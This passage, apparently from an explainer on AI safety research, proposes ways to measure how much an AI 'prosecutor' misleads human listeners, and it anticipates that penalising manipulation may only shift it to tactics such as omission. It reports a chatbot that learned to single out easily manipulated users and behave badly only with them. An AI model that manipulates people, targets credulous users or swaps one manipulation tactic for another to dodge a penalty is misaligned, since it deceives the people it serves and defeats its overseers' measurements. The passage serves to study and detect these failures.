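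Even 42 strategies and an omission score make a fixed list. To catch manipulation that nobody has listed, the researchers need human listeners. They could randomly assign some people to hear one of the prosecutors and others to read all the evidence, then calculate

misleading effect = average belief after the argument − average belief after reading all the evidence

If people who heard the prosecutor put the chance of guilt at 82 per cent and people who read everything put it at 55 per cent, the misleading effect would be 27 points. A fair speech may also move people further than a dry list of evidence, so a third group should hear an honest advocate who covers both sides. Nobody should tell the listeners that whatever the prosecutor reveals is true.

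The researchers should look at individual listeners as well as averages. Williams and colleagues found that when only 2 per cent of simulated users were easy to manipulate, their chatbot learned to identify those users and behave badly only with them. A penalised prosecutor might likewise learn to misbehave only with credulous jurors, which would barely change the average.

If the penalised prosecutor omits more than the unpenalised one, the penalty has caused displacement. It might instead omit less, which would mean that penalising some forms of manipulation also discourages others. If the researchers did find displacement, they could add omission to the penalty, train again and see whether the misleading effect falls or the prosecutor switches to another tactic.
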